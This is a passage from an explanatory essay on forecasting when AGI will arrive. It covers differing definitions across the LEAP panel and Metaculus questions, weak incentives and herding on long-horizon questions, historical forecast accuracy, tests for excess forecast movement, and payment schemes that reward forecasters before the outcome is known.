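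The LEAP dates need an adjustment before anyone compares them with the rest. The panel's experts put an 80% chance on a majority of panellists agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. An unconditional median requires a conditional probability of 50/80 = 62.5%. The experts put the conditional 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, and halfway between those is about 2057. (Medians from a group don't have to combine this neatly.)

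LEAP's threshold is also high. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panellists were also predicting what other panellists would say, and those answers could lag behind the technology by years.

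Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement, though. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the AI described in the site's stronger question would arrive by 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, superforecasters in that year's existential risk tournament used the same definition and gave only a 25% chance by 2048. The two groups had similar information, but their forecasts were well over a decade apart.

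One result suggests that forecasters do pay attention to the questions' exact criteria. In October 2025, the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question was that the first superintelligent AI would arrive 32.8 months after weakly general AI. Adding that gap to the weaker question's median at the time gives July 2030, three years before forecasters expected a machine that could pass the stronger question's tests. Adding medians is imprecise, and only 332 people had answered the question about the gap. Still, if forecasters had taken "general AI" in its everyday sense, they would hardly have expected superintelligence to come first. The stronger question's robot test probably explains the later date.

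### Forecasting without a scoreboard

The weaker question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200. Its spot score counts only the forecast in place on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so it doesn't reflect anything forecasters have learned about AI since then. Forecasters won't see their average score over the question's lifetime until it resolves.

Rewards that arrive decades later give forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate. A $100 prize payable in 2050 is worth about $39 today at 4% interest, and less given the chance that the organiser no longer exists by then. Traders in a market also have to tie up their own capital. The lack of feedback probably does more harm, because an organiser can't use the Good Judgment Project's methods of weighting and adjusting forecasts without resolved questions.

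Copying is a further problem, because the site shows the median to every forecaster. Someone who copies a bad median soon gets a bad score on a question that closes next month, but not on this one.

Suppose 100 people all forecast 2040. Then 20 of them do fresh research and conclude that 2030 is right, while the other 80 copy whatever the site shows. If the site shows the median, it never moves from 2040. If the site shows the average, it drops to 2038. The 80 copiers then move to 2038, which lowers the average to 2036.4, and to 2035.1 in the next round. The crowd will eventually reach 2030, but anyone who understands the copying can predict every revision along the way. Copiers also make the crowd look larger than it is, so 1,900 forecasters may amount to only a handful of independent ones.

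### The record over decades

Tetlock ran one of the few tests of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that more countries would get nuclear weapons, or that borders would move, within 5, 10 and 25 years. When he and his colleagues scored the answers decades later, the specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecasts reached further ahead. Both subjects have long histories and change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than AI.

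Comparisons of forecast accuracy over different time horizons, such as Prieto's on Metaculus, cover at most a few years for AI questions and are too imprecise to rule out a large decline in accuracy as the horizon lengthens. Similarly, Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting programs now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how quickly their accuracy declines on other kinds of questions.

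Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an earlier poll, from 1972, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long AI would take to reach adult human level. Of these, 17% said 20 years, which was far too early, 19% said 50 years, and 25% said more than 50. Fifty years from the poll was 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so whether the 19% were nearly right or badly wrong again depends on the definition of human level.

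Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 about when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date was 2040, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022. No such machine existed by 2022, but this is almost no evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

Nearer-term milestones are a little more informative. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' earlier forecasts with what happened. The researchers expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by mid-2020, and the essay dates that achievement to 2021. They also expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, which the essay lists as not yet achieved. Its author admits that such dates are hard to pin down and partly subjective.

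The existential risk tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether accuracy on near-term questions could identify whose distant forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure skill well, so a weak relationship would be hard to detect. If luck accounts for 70% of the differences in people's scores, for example, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.2 × √0.3 = 0.11, and 169 people are too few to distinguish that from zero. A strong relationship would probably have been detectable.

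In the AI Digest survey, too, people who expected human-level AI early and people who expected it late were about equally accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests a good reason for this. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree less about next year's scores than about what high scores mean for real work, so accurate benchmark forecasts alone can't settle their disagreement.

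### Drift, luck and a test

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the forecasts they might make next year, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who says 20% today but expects to say 40% next year should therefore say something closer to 40% now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) reports that most of the prominent forecasters it tracks moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. Almost everyone who revised during 2025 then moved later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The author admits to having a feeling about the direction of their own next revision, which by this rule is a reason to make it immediately.

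Dates have a complication. Suppose it is the start of 2020 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, so that the expected wait is ten years and the expected date is 2030. A year passes and nothing happens. The expected wait is still ten years, so the date becomes 2031. The forecaster made no mistake, because there was a 10% chance that the date would have turned out to be 2021:

90% × 2031 + 10% × 2021 = 2030

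People revise a forecast only while the question is open, so the predicted date in a sound forecast of this kind moves a year later every year. Müller and Bostrom mention the old complaint that AGI is always about 25 years away. Their respondents estimated 27 or 28 years. The estimate was 24 years in the 2023 survey and among the LEAP experts, though it was 38 in a 2022 survey. A forecaster who believed in a constant 2.7% chance each year would consistently estimate 25 years, without contradiction. Drift towards earlier dates, as on Metaculus in 2022 and 2023, needs more explanation.

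Several forecast revisions in the same direction can be due to chance. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, five in a row will share a direction one time in 16. The many forecasters who moved together in early 2026 add little evidence of a real trend, since they were all reacting to the same new models. Extending a trend in forecasts is also not necessarily more accurate than using the forecasts themselves. A reader who fitted a line to Metaculus forecasts from 2022 and early 2023 found the predicted date of AGI moving 16 years earlier per year, which would have put its arrival at October 31, 2023.

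The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that needs no knowledge of what the right forecast was. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, set out the result behind it:

Expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability, and p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Let q be next year's forecast. If today's forecast is sound, q averages p, so the expected squared change is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²). Because p and the average of q cancel, this is also the average of q² minus p², so the two sides are equal.

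| Path of the forecast | Squared movement | Uncertainty removed | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, then the event happens | 0.49 | 0.21 | +0.28 |
| 30%, then it doesn't | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| 30%, 60%, 30%, 60%, 30% | 0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |
| 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |

If 30% is the right forecast, the first row happens 30% of the time and the second 70%, so the excess averages 0.3 × 0.28 − 0.7 × 0.12 = 0. Because a right forecast can still produce a positive or negative excess on a single path, one path isn't enough to judge the forecasts. If the average over many questions is positive, the forecasts swing too much, and if it is negative, they move too little for the certainty they gain.

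The fourth row shows a weakness, because a steady climb from 30% to 70% barely registers even though it is what people mean by predictable drift. Better ways to detect drift are to check whether changes in the forecast average zero over many questions, or whether today's forecast predicts the next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a version of the second check on AI agents. A positive slope means the agents become entrenched, with high beliefs tending to rise further, and a negative slope means they over-react.

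Random noise can also make a sensible crowd look erratic. If a published probability varies at random with a standard deviation of σ, each step adds 2σ² to the measured movement. With a standard deviation of three percentage points and weekly readings, noise adds 52 × 2 × 0.03² ≈ 0.09 over a year, more than a third of the greatest possible uncertainty.

For dates, the test replaces p with the expected date and p(1 − p) with the variance. Metaculus publishes medians and quartiles, so the test can be applied only roughly. Between February and October 2025, the stronger question's median moved 3.2 years later, while the middle half of the distribution widened from 11.5 years to 16.7. Uncertainty should fall, on average, as a forecast moves, but here it rose. This suggests excess movement, as does the median's later return to 2030, but the evidence is a single forecast history from a changing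 group of people.

AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group made its November update after using a METR estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and list possible reasons. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher about that autumn's wave of revisions and thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.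 If he is right, at least the direction of the November revisions was predictable.

### Rewards before the outcome

An organiser who can't wait for AGI could pay forecasters according to how close they come to a later forecast, such as the crowd's probability in 2029. If the 2029 crowd is unbiased and better informed, forecasters today should expect its probability to match their own on average, so they earn most by reporting what they believe. This incentive fails when the crowd is biased. Someone who believes the right answer is 60%, but expects the crowd to move only from 20% to 30% by 2029, earns most by saying 30%. The tournament's reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, has the same weakness and also lacks the three years of extra evidence.

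A chain of such payments would be better. The 2026 forecasters are paid by how well they predict the 2029 forecast, the 2029 forecasters by how well they predict the 2032 one, and so on until the question resolves and the last group is paid by how well it predicted the outcome. Each group then has reason to be honest if it expects the next group to be honest. The chain depends on people in 2026 believing that somebody will still be running it at the end, and on the outcome being clear.

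Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on intermediate milestones, partly because the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate on. A milestone is more informative when people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it late give it very different probabilities. If the first group gives a benchmark result a 60% chance and the second gives it 55%, the result shifts the odds between the two views by a factor of only 1.09 when it happens, and it would take eight such results in a row to double them. If the probabilities are 60% and 10%, one result shifts the odds sixfold. Given what Lifland and Erdil disagree about, useful milestones would probably concern the work that companies hand over to AI, which is harder to define and slower to measure than a test score.
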